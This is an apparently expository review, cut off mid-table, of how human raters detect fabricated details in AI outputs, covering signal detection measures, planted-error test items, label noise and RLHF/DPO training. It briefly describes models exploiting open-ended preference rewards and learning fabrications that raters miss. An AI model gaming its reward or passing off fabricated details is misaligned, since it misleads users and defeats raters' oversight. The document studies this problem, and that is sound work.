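# How well human raters detect fabricated details in AI model outputs

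## Fabricated details, human raters and preference training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that sometimes contain specifics with no basis in fact, such as a paper nobody wrote or the wrong year for a real event. The usual term for this is hallucination, but different authors use it to mean different things. A fabricated detail is a narrower category: a specific claim in a model's output (a name, date, number, event or citation) that is false or has no basis.

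Companies that build AI models pay raters (called labelers or annotators in many papers) to judge model outputs, both to measure how good a model is and to train it further. Their judgments can help reduce fabrication only to the extent that raters notice it, and a small error in fluent text is easy to overlook.

### A biography with one wrong date

For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies and paid freelancers to check every fact against Wikipedia. One biography, from the search-based system PerplexityAI, included the sentence "On November 25th, 2023, Glover Teixeira became an American citizen." According to Wikipedia, Teixeira, a Brazilian-born fighter, became a citizen in November 2020.

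Now imagine that sentence inside a biography of about 150 words in which everything else is right. PerplexityAI's biographies averaged 151 words and about 41 separate facts, so the rater has some forty things to check and one to find. The sentence is grammatical and plausible, and no less precise than its true neighbours. (There is one wrinkle. The study came out in May 2023, when the date still lay in the future, so for a few months a reader with a calendar could have caught the error without looking anything up.)

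Wikipedia supported only 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies from that period and 71.5% in PerplexityAI's, while a text with one wrong date among forty facts would score 97.5%. The text with one error is more useful for thinking about raters, because they have only one thing to catch or miss.

### False, unsupported, disputed

A single sentence in a good source contradicts the Teixeira date, but many fabrications can't be checked that way. Another PerplexityAI biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. Her Wikipedia page does not mention the film, and the film's page does not mention her. The only evidence against the claim is the absence of a credit that should be mentioned somewhere if it were notable. Such a claim is unsupported but could still be true. When Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's errors by hand, seven were of this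 kind, and finding them required reading a whole page.

A disputed claim has evidence both for and against it. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined and labelled each as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The last label also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. The boundaries between these labels are not sharp. When a second set of annotators rechecked 100 of the claims using web search, their agreement with the first set was 0.619, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

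Studies of raters often merge these distinctions when scoring. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) let raters label a sentence inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or accurate, then counted the first three as "inaccurate". This does little harm when measuring fabricated details, since false and baseless claims both belong under that heading. Disputed claims fit badly because each side of a real dispute has supporters, so a model that repeats one side has not made anything up.

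### Support and truth

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that a claim can be true even if the document at hand does not support it, and that a document can support a false claim. The biography study includes an example of the second kind from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's text credited the Indian film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with "various debutant director awards" for the film *Kick*, but a Wikipedia table correctly listed only one, so a model that repeated the text would be wrong despite having a source.

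Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the distinction into two tests for an answer with a reference answer beside it:

- *Faithfulness*: the answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support.
- *Factual correctness*: the answer fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue.

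Suppose the question is when Teixeira became an American citizen, and the reference answer is just "2020". The answer "2020" passes both tests. "2023" fails both, and so does "December 2020", which has the right year but the wrong month. The two tests give different results for "November 2020". The month is correct, but the reference gives only the year, so the faithfulness test marks a true answer as a hallucination.

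Grading raters requires a truth label for each claim, meaning the verdict that the study treats as correct. If the truth labels come from the faithfulness test, a rater who correctly accepts "November 2020" is counted as having missed a fabrication.

### What the rater has to answer

A study could show a rater only the sentence about Teixeira's citizenship and ask whether the evidence supports it, which takes one search and perhaps a minute. It could instead show the whole biography and ask whether it contains an error. The rater then has to decide which of forty facts to check, and may answer "yes" for the wrong reason. If the error is in the date, a rater who doubts the birthplace and never looks at the date still gives the right verdict. Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores from single claims with scores from whole responses, even when both are called hallucination detection.

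Or the study could show raters two biographies and ask which is better. The answer to this third question usually becomes the training label, although raters aren't asked whether the biographies are true. A rater may prefer a biography because it reads well or covers more of the career.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. They also scored each output's quality from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes/no questions about it, including whether it contained a "hallucination". OpenAI used only the rankings to train the reward model, which turns human preferences into a score, and used the yes/no answers to evaluate the result. On tasks where the output should use only information from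 the prompt, InstructGPT fabricated information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from.

The instructions widened the gap further. OpenAI told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when producing training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. When ranking outputs for training, a contractor who had noticed the wrong date could therefore put that biography first and still be following the instructions.

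*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how much factual errors affect people's overall ratings of model outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in 900 outputs, and another group rated the same outputs for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. The effect of factual errors may appear weak partly because crowdworkers also marked the errors, and an error that neither group noticed could not affect the marks or the ratings.

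### From preferences to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers, and trains it further in three steps.

The model writes several answers to one prompt and a rater ranks them. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. For each pair, the preference label records the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, but not the rater's reasons.

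**Fitting a reward model.** A second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually link these numbers to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

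If two answers have equal scores, raters are expected to choose each one half the time. If one answer leads by 1, they are expected to choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. In practice, the scores predict choices imperfectly, partly because raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors.

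**Optimising the language model.** The language model now answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Unchecked, this would push it into strange territory where the reward model's scores mean little, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

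$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its distribution of answers has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The reward model stands in for the raters in this step, so no person has to read the answers. It could not learn from the raters about anything they overlooked when they made the pairs.

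A popular variant drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has a known solution: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x$$

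Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so the last term cancels. Call the surviving term, the one with the logarithm, $s(y)$. The loss then contains nothing but the language model, its starting point and the pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer as a whole and lowers that of the rejected one. If raters preferred the biography with the wrong date, the update makes that date more likely, along with everything they liked.

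Human preferences are no longer the only source of reward, and for some kinds of training they are not the main one. When a program can check the outcome, as with a mathematical answer or code that has to pass tests, developers reward correctness directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. A program can also check answers to simple factual questions, for example by looking for the year 2020, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) includes the presence of a fact among its examples of checkable rewards. Open-ended requests such as "Tell me about Glover Teixeira" are harder to check this way.

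Developers still use preference training for such open-ended requests, often late in the process. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's openly documented training recipe, which has eight stages and puts RLHF last because a preference reward on an open-ended task is the easiest for a model to exploit. The recipe relies on public data and involved no new human annotation. AI judges can also supply preference labels, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the trained model may inherit the judge's biases. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that some developers replace the single verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge scores one at a time. A rubric can include accuracy, which the question "which is better?" leaves out. Someone still has to check whether the judge gets accuracy right, and Jain and colleagues checked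 their own AI fact-checker by comparing its verdicts with those of trained human raters.

### Four ways a judgment can turn out

When a rater decides whether to flag an item as fabricated, and a truth label exists for that item, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Rater flags it | Rater accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is fabricated** | Hit | Miss |
| **Item is supported** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

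In the Teixeira biography, flagging the citizenship date is a hit and leaving it unflagged is a miss. Flagging his true birthplace is a false alarm, and leaving it unflagged is a correct rejection. This scheme comes from signal detection theory, where a correct rejection means that the observer correctly judged that no signal was present.

The percentage of correct judgments obscures most of this. A rater who accepts all forty facts without reading them judges 39 correctly (97.5%) but catches no fabrications. A rater who flags all forty has a perfect hit rate but is no more useful. A fair measure has to account for both hits and false alarms. It also has to measure separately how well a rater can tell fabricated items from supported ones (sensitivity, or d′) and how much suspicion the rater needs before flagging anything (the criterion).

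"False positive" can mean opposite errors in this literature, so readers need to check which verdict counts as positive before comparing rates. Papers about wrong answers that pass as right often use the term for what the table calls a miss, because they treat "correct" as the positive result. Valjakka and colleagues treat "hallucinated" as the positive result, so their false positive is a false alarm, meaning a correct answer that somebody flagged.

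The next questions are how well human raters can detect fabricated details and what happens during preference training to the details they miss.

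## Preparing test items whose truth is known

Researchers need to know which items are fabricated before they can count hits and false alarms. They can collect errors that a model made by itself or edit errors into a correct text.

### Natural errors or planted ones

The main reason to use natural errors is that raters meet them in real work. However, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for hallucination detectors, describes them as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to label. A researcher who instead changes "November 2020" to "November 2023" in a biography known to be correct already has the label and the exact position of the error.

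Natural errors also have to be found before a researcher can use them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used two collections of faulty computer code at OpenAI. One contained bugs that ChatGPT had made and a rater had noticed during routine labelling. The other contained bugs that contractors had inserted by hand, after checking that an AI reviewer missed each one at least once in three tries. People caught the natural bugs more easily, as one would expect, since somebody had already caught them once. A test built from known natural errors will therefore tend to overestimate how well raters detect errors.

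Planted errors can suffer from the same selection if the researcher verifies them badly. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), one person inserted false information into 88 good answers to Korean questions. Three reviewers then looked for the errors, and the researchers discarded 34 answers in which the reviewers couldn't identify any. Some of those 34 may have been bad items, with an "error" that was arguably true, but others may have been the subtle fabrications that a study of raters needs.

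A safer method is to show the verifier the edit and the evidence, and ask only whether the new version is false. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* with long research reports written by AI agents. They first ran a pilot study to find the kinds of errors such reports contain (misattributed citations, reversed causes, overstated findings), then edited errors of those kinds into real sentences and checked each one by hand. They hid the edited sentences among others that PhD students were labelling in their own specialties. About a month after the labelling ended, they showed these experts the hidden sentences and explained how they had made them, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

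A middle course, which Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural, is to provoke the model into making errors without writing them for it. One dataset was built by withholding the document the model needed to answer the question, and another by picking real user queries that were likely to cause errors. The errors are the model's own, but they tend to be the kind the set-up provokes, and someone still has to label them.

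### Telltale wording

A planted error may differ from a correct answer in ways unrelated to truth. *PARALLAX* (2026) measures how well wording alone separates right answers from wrong ones in four benchmarks. It uses AUC, the probability that a random fabricated answer looks more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT generated. It was 0.89 on a legal set, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions.

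A human rater who gets no feedback might never learn these cues. But researchers couldn't tell from the rater's score whether that was the case, so it is better to remove the cues.

Length is the easiest cue to overlook. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones and to vary more in length, both in models' own outputs and in HaluEval. Matching the lengths of true and false items therefore removes a cue that raters would have on the job. That seems acceptable if the aim is to learn whether they notice false details, but the score no longer reflects everything they could use in practice.

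*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of fabricated citations, includes a simple check for whether superficial features reveal which citations are fabricated. A basic statistical classifier received only the title length, number of authors and year. It did 4.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common label, just under the benchmark's 5-point threshold for an exploitable shortcut. Planted citations that pass this check may still differ from real fabrications. For most types, the benchmark had only about 5 to 20 real fabrications for comparison, too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

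### Claim, sentence, span or response

The researcher also has to decide what the rater judges. Single claims give the most precise verdicts, but somebody must first split the text into claims, and a claim can become unclear without the surrounding text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film.

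Sentences don't need to be split up, but they often contain several claims. The usual rule, which Huang and colleagues follow, is that one unsupported part makes the whole sentence unsupported. Raters can still guess correctly by luck, though this is less likely than with a whole response.

Marked spans, where the rater highlights the faulty words, show what the rater noticed but are harder to score. In the sentence about Teixeira's citizenship, one rater might highlight "2023", another the full date and a third the entire sentence, and all three have found the error. Belikova and Rykov examined a dataset in which several people had marked the same outputs. In 22.3% of the pairs of markings that differed, one marking lay inside the other. When they scored individual annotators' markings that fell inside the area marked by the others, a rule that requires identical boundaries gave an average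 of 0.03 out of 1, while a rule that accepts any marking inside that area gave them all full credit. The second rule is too lenient, since it also gives full credit for highlighting a single character in each error.

Letting raters highlight any span also causes a problem for signal detection, because a false-alarm rate is the share of supported items that raters wrongly flag, and a text has no definite number of supported spans. The simplest remedy is to divide the text into units beforehand, usually sentences, ask raters for a verdict on each, and then have them highlight the problem in any sentence they flag. Hit and false-alarm rates can be calculated from the verdicts, and the highlights show whether a rater who flagged a fabricated sentence had found the actual error.

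### How far to trust the labels

Planting an error in a text establishes that one detail is false, but not whether the rest is true. If the supposedly clean version already contains an error that nobody noticed, a careful rater who flags it is scored as raising a false alarm.

Labels for natural errors usually come from a majority vote among several annotators. Combining their judgments reduces labeling mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that after two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, rising to 89% on items where two of them agreed.

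Published datasets contain labelling errors too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used AI models to pick out 344 whose labels looked doubtful. After inspecting those by hand, they judged 117 of the 1,749 (6.7%) to be mislabelled and another 159 (9.1%) to be ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on whether the reader knew that "United" and "the Red Devils" both mean Manchester United. The true totals may be higher, because nobody inspected the other 1,405 examples.

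The mistakes follow a pattern. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a re-annotation of RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model outputs with errors marked by people. The new annotations mark at least one error in 676 outputs where the original annotators had marked none. Of the 3,540 error spans added in total, 39% were generalisations that went beyond the source and 25% were slips in numbers or logic, both of which are easy to overlook.

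In Huang and colleagues' study, experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden test sentences correctly. Roughly four in five of those sentences contained a planted error, so a rater who flagged every sentence would have scored about 80%. The experts must have accepted between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. The researchers then had AI agents dispute the experts' labels with evidence, and the experts decided each dispute. After three rounds with successively stronger agents, accuracy on the hidden sentences was 90.9%. This is a good reason for a study that needs a reliable answer key to treat its first labels as a draft.

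### Disagreement about where the errors are

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) had two crowd workers highlight errors in each of a set of short AI-written hotel descriptions. It compared the two workers' highlights using F1, a score that is 1 when two sets match completely and 0 when nothing matches. When any overlap counted as a match, F1 was 0.34 for hotels with long source descriptions and 0.28 for those with short ones. When a match also required the same error type, F1 fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

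These figures reflect the workers as much as the task. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing. Experts reviewed a sample of the highlights and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a similar result for texts generated from data, where a review found only 45.3% of 108 human annotations correct.

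More careful people also disagree, at least on hard cases. Five members of Seo's team inspected the 344 examples the team had selected as doubtful, with two people checking each one, and spent about four minutes per example. In the first round they agreed on 52.4%. Agreement should be higher on ordinary items.

### The SAFE comparison

In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared crowd labels with those from SAFE, a program that splits a long answer into facts and checks each one using a language model and Google searches. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's labels matched the crowd's on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. If that sample is typical, the crowd was wrong on at least 21% of the facts (76% of the 28% in dispute) and SAFE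 on at least 7%. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

Later work suggests a different objection, that the crowd annotators had fewer sources than SAFE. Their labels came from the biography study by Min and colleagues, which had them check facts against preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the whole web. The page on the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, doesn't say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does. An annotator who followed the instructions would therefore reject a true claim, and the disagreement would count in SAFE's favor.

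Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access relabel 786 facts from the same biography task. SAFE matched the annotators' majority verdict on 84.5% of the facts, and a cheaper checker that tries Wikipedia first and then Google matched it on 89.3%, so part of the original gap probably came from the labels. SAFE did worse on harder material. It was 55.9% accurate on the research reports in *DeepFact*, while Huang and colleagues' own checker, which reads whole documents, was 83.4% accurate with the same underlying model and 87.2% accurate with a newer one.

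### What a wrong key does to d′

Sensitivity is calculated from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A rater who flags 70% of fabricated items and 20% of supported ones has a d′ of 0.524 − (−0.842), or about 1.37.

Now suppose that a tenth of the items labelled "fabricated" are really supported, and a tenth of those labelled "supported" are really fabricated. The rater behaves exactly as before, but the observed rates are mixtures:

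$$H_{\text{obs}} = 0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.65$$

$$F_{\text{obs}} = 0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.25$$

The measured d′ falls to 1.06, and the drop is larger for better raters. A rater who never made a mistake would have an observed hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, which give a d′ of 2.56, so no rater can be expected to score higher than that with this key.

If the researcher audits a random sample of labels and estimates the error rate $e$, assumed equal in both classes, the damage is reversible:

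$$H = \frac{(1-e)H_{\text{obs}} - eF_{\text{obs}}}{1-2e}$$

Putting in 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1 gives back 0.70. Swapping the two observed rates gives back the false-alarm rate of 0.20.

All this assumes that the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the rater's. The RAGTruth re-annotation gives reason to doubt that, because raters are likely to overlook the same errors that labellers do. Suppose the same rater judges 100 fabricated and 100 supported items, catching 70 of the fabrications and flagging 20 of the supported items. If the labellers missed 20 fabrications, all among the 30 that the rater missed, the key lists 80 fabrications, of which the rater caught 70, and 120 supported items, of which the rater flagged 20. The measured d′ is then 2.12. A bad key can therefore make raters look worse than they are, or much better if its mistakes match theirs.

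### A checklist for the items

1. Make two versions of each answer that differ in one detail, such as Teixeira's citizenship in 2020 and in 2023. Two separately generated answers with errors edited into one, as in the pairs that Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built for *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, differ in much else besides.
2. Have someone who didn't make the edit confirm from the evidence that it is false, and have someone check everything else in the clean version. Write down what the error is and where. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors comparing reviews of code agreed more often when they had a description of the planted bug.
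3. Keep the length, precision and tone equal. Zhao and colleagues, in an experiment on how errors spread through a text, changed Harrison Ford's birth date from "July 13, 1942" to "July 14, 1943", which leaves no stylistic trace. Then run a simple classifier over all the items to look for traces nobody thought of.
4. Include a few attention checks that any attentive reader would pass. One of Schmidtová's described a Dubai hotel as having views across the Hudson River. Decide in advance what to do with raters who fail, and leave these items out of d′, which they would inflate.
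5. Never show a rater both versions of an answer. Half the raters should get one and half the other, because anyone who sees both can find the planted detail by comparing them. Son and colleagues saw this with AI judges: GPT-4o identified 9 of 54 planted errors when it received the corrupted answer alone, and 26 when it received the original as well.

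## Measuring sensitivity and response bias in single judgments

Once the items have truth labels, researchers can show them to a rater one at a time and count hits and false alarms. Signal detection theory turns those counts into separate measures of sensitivity and response bias.

### Suspicion and a threshold

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory to Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century psychologist who asked why people comparing two slightly different weights sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier. Fechner proposed that the feeling of heaviness varies at random from one lift to the next, so an 18-gram weight occasionally feels heavier than a 20-gram one. On this account, people who make the mistake are correctly reporting a misleading feeling, not guessing. In the 1950s, psychologists extended the idea to yes/no judgments about one item at a time.

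A rater checking claims feels some amount of suspicion about each one. When these amounts are plotted, the supported claims form a hump, which the theory assumes is a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The fabricated claims form a second hump, which is further to the right, toward more suspicion, if the rater can detect them at all. The humps overlap because some true claims sound odd and some fabrications sound fine.

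The rater sets a threshold of suspicion and flags every claim they find more suspicious than that. The hit rate is the share of fabricated claims above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To catch more fabrications without also flagging more supported claims, the rater needs the distributions of suspicion for the two kinds of claims to overlap less.

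### From two rates to d′ and c

We measure suspicion from the centre of its distribution for supported details, in standard deviations of that distribution. We assume for now that the distribution for fabricated details has the same spread. The distance between the two centres is then d′, the sensitivity.

If the rater flags a share $F$ of supported items, the threshold is at $-z(F)$. If the rater flags a share $H$ of fabricated items, the threshold is also at $d' - z(H)$. Setting these equal gives $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, the formula from the previous section.

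The criterion $c$ is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the humps, which is at $d'/2$:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

At $c = 0$ the rater favours neither verdict. A positive $c$ means the rater needs strong suspicion to flag a claim and so tends to accept claims, while a negative $c$ means they flag readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. Wixted's article uses one sign in its text and the other in a table, so a published $c$ is worth checking against the raw rates.

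The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $z$ is then infinite. One correction replaces a rate of 1 with $1 - 0.5/n$ and a rate of 0 with $0.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of items of that kind. The log-linear correction instead adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, for every rater. Stanislaw and Todorov cite evidence that the log-linear correction may work better, though the first correction is more common. For a rater who flags all of 50 fabrications, both give a hit rate of 0.99. Wixted advises researchers to fix the test if many raters have rates of 0 or 1, because it may be too easy or too short.

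### Two raters with the same sensitivity

Rater A flags readily and rater B is cautious. Their hit rates are far apart, yet both have a d′ of about 1.095.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.137 |
| Criterion c | −0.29 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy, half the items fabricated | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy, 5% of items fabricated | 61% | 84.5% |

Rater A scores slightly higher than rater B when half the items are fabricated, but B scores much higher when 5% are, although neither rater has changed. In the second case, someone who accepts every item without reading it scores 95%, which is higher than either rater.

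Two judges can also be equally accurate but have opposite biases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether language models call an external tool when they should. Two models had accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases where calling was right and cases where it was wrong. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. They distinguished the two kinds of case about equally well, so the first model needed to call the tool more often and the second less often.

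Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults. Managers of raters face the same choice of remedy. Training rater B to recognise fabrications might achieve less than telling B to flag more.

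### The threshold that maximises accuracy

To get the most verdicts right, a rater should flag an item whenever it is more likely fabricated than supported. This depends on the prevalence $p$, the share of items that contain a fabrication, and on the heights of the two curves at that level of suspicion. At a distance $x$ above the midpoint, the ratio of the heights is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-d'/2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+d'/2)^2/2}} = e^{d'x}$$

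The item is more likely fabricated if $p\,e^{d'x}$ exceeds $1-p$. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

$$c = \frac{\ln[(1-p)/p]}{d'}$$

The threshold that maximizes accuracy is 0 when half the items are fabricated. At 5% prevalence and a d′ of 1.095, it is 2.69, and only 1.6% of fabrications exceed it. Out of 2,000 items, 100 of them fabricated, the rater would flag one or two fabrications and about one true claim. Accuracy would be 95.02%, compared with 95% for accepting everything. More sensitive raters would catch more fabrications at their best threshold, 32% with a d′ of 2 and 70% with a d′ of 3 at the same prevalence. But a study that pays ordinary raters for accuracy on realistic material gives them an incentive to accept nearly everything.

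The way out is to decide what each kind of error costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general rule in a framework for testing how well people work with an AI assistant. Let $k$ be the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss, divided by the value of a correct acceptance plus the cost of a false alarm. The best criterion becomes

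$$c = \frac{\ln[(1-p)/p] - \ln k}{d'}$$

At 5% prevalence, a $k$ of 19 exactly offsets the rarity of fabrications, so the rater should use the neutral threshold, which catches 71% of fabrications and wrongly flags 29% of true claims. The formula can also be solved for the $k$ that would make a rater's threshold ideal at this prevalence, which is about 26 for A and about 10 for B. We therefore can't judge whether either rater is too suspicious or too trusting without first deciding how much worse a missed fabrication is than a false flag.

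In signal detection terms, Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance on AI as the use of a decision threshold that doesn't suit the stakes. They recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that the test penalises raters who suspect everything. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes the theory as a framework for comparing users' trust in language models with the models' trustworthiness in settings such as nuclear power generation, where using an unreliable model can cause harm and ignoring a reliable one loses its benefits.

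### When fabrications become rare

People tend to move their thresholds when what they are looking for becomes rare. In a mock baggage-screening task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, skin lesions and other targets.

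Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. According to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session.

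The rarity of a particular kind of target can matter too. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If raters behave the same way, they could, for example, keep catching invented citations while missing rarer errors such as changed dates.

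Whether raters miss a larger share of fabrications as models produce fewer of them may depend on whether they get feedback on their accuracy. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 participants who received feedback after each trial missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner on displays without one. Among the 98 who received no feedback, misses did not reliably change, but false alarms rose. Cox suggests that people who find few targets and get no feedback suspect that they are missing some.

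*How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar split for images of skin lesions. Low prevalence made online volunteers more reluctant to flag a lesion when they received feedback, but without feedback this effect disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed. A block of rare targets with feedback also left participants more reluctant in the next block, which suggests that raters who have just reviewed outputs with few fabrications could remain reluctant to flag them in a batch with many.

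The skin-lesion task is more like judging a claim than the letter search is, because the viewer can see the evidence and the difficulty lies in interpreting it. The same is true of the task in *You shall not pass*, in which people decided whether two faces matched, as someone checking identity cards would. People were more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches were rare, and the authors attribute this to a shift in the criterion. None of these experiments involved checking facts in text.

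Raters ordinarily get little explicit feedback, because nobody has truth labels for new outputs. Based on Cox's results, that would lead to more false alarms, not more misses. But raters who look facts up get feedback from the search itself. A rater who has checked forty facts and found them all correct has good reason to expect the next forty to be correct too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, cites earlier work showing that such expectations substantially affect performance. The visual-search result therefore probably applies better to raters who check carefully than to those who judge on impression.

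A test in which half the items are fabricated is efficient, but its hit rate may overestimate the hit rate in real work, where fabrications are rarer. The test's d′ still applies to real work if this rarity shifts only the raters' threshold for calling an item fabricated. But if raters also stop reading or checking earlier, they will never reach some of the errors, and d′ for whole responses will fall too.

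*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as particularly stubborn, but several methods reduce it. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback lower the threshold, and the change persists when targets become rare again. Higher rewards for rare targets also help, although in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* prevalence influenced people more than reward did. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants picked the element most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target was present. This simpler method greatly reduced the effect and needed no training. Raters could do the equivalent by naming the most doubtful claim in every response, including responses they believe to be correct.

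### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A yes/no verdict reveals only which side of the threshold an item fell on. Asking how sure the rater is gives much more information for little extra effort. Suppose a rater judges 100 fabricated and 100 supported claims on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Fabricated claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 4, surely fabricated | 50 | 14 |
| 3, probably fabricated | 21 | 15 |
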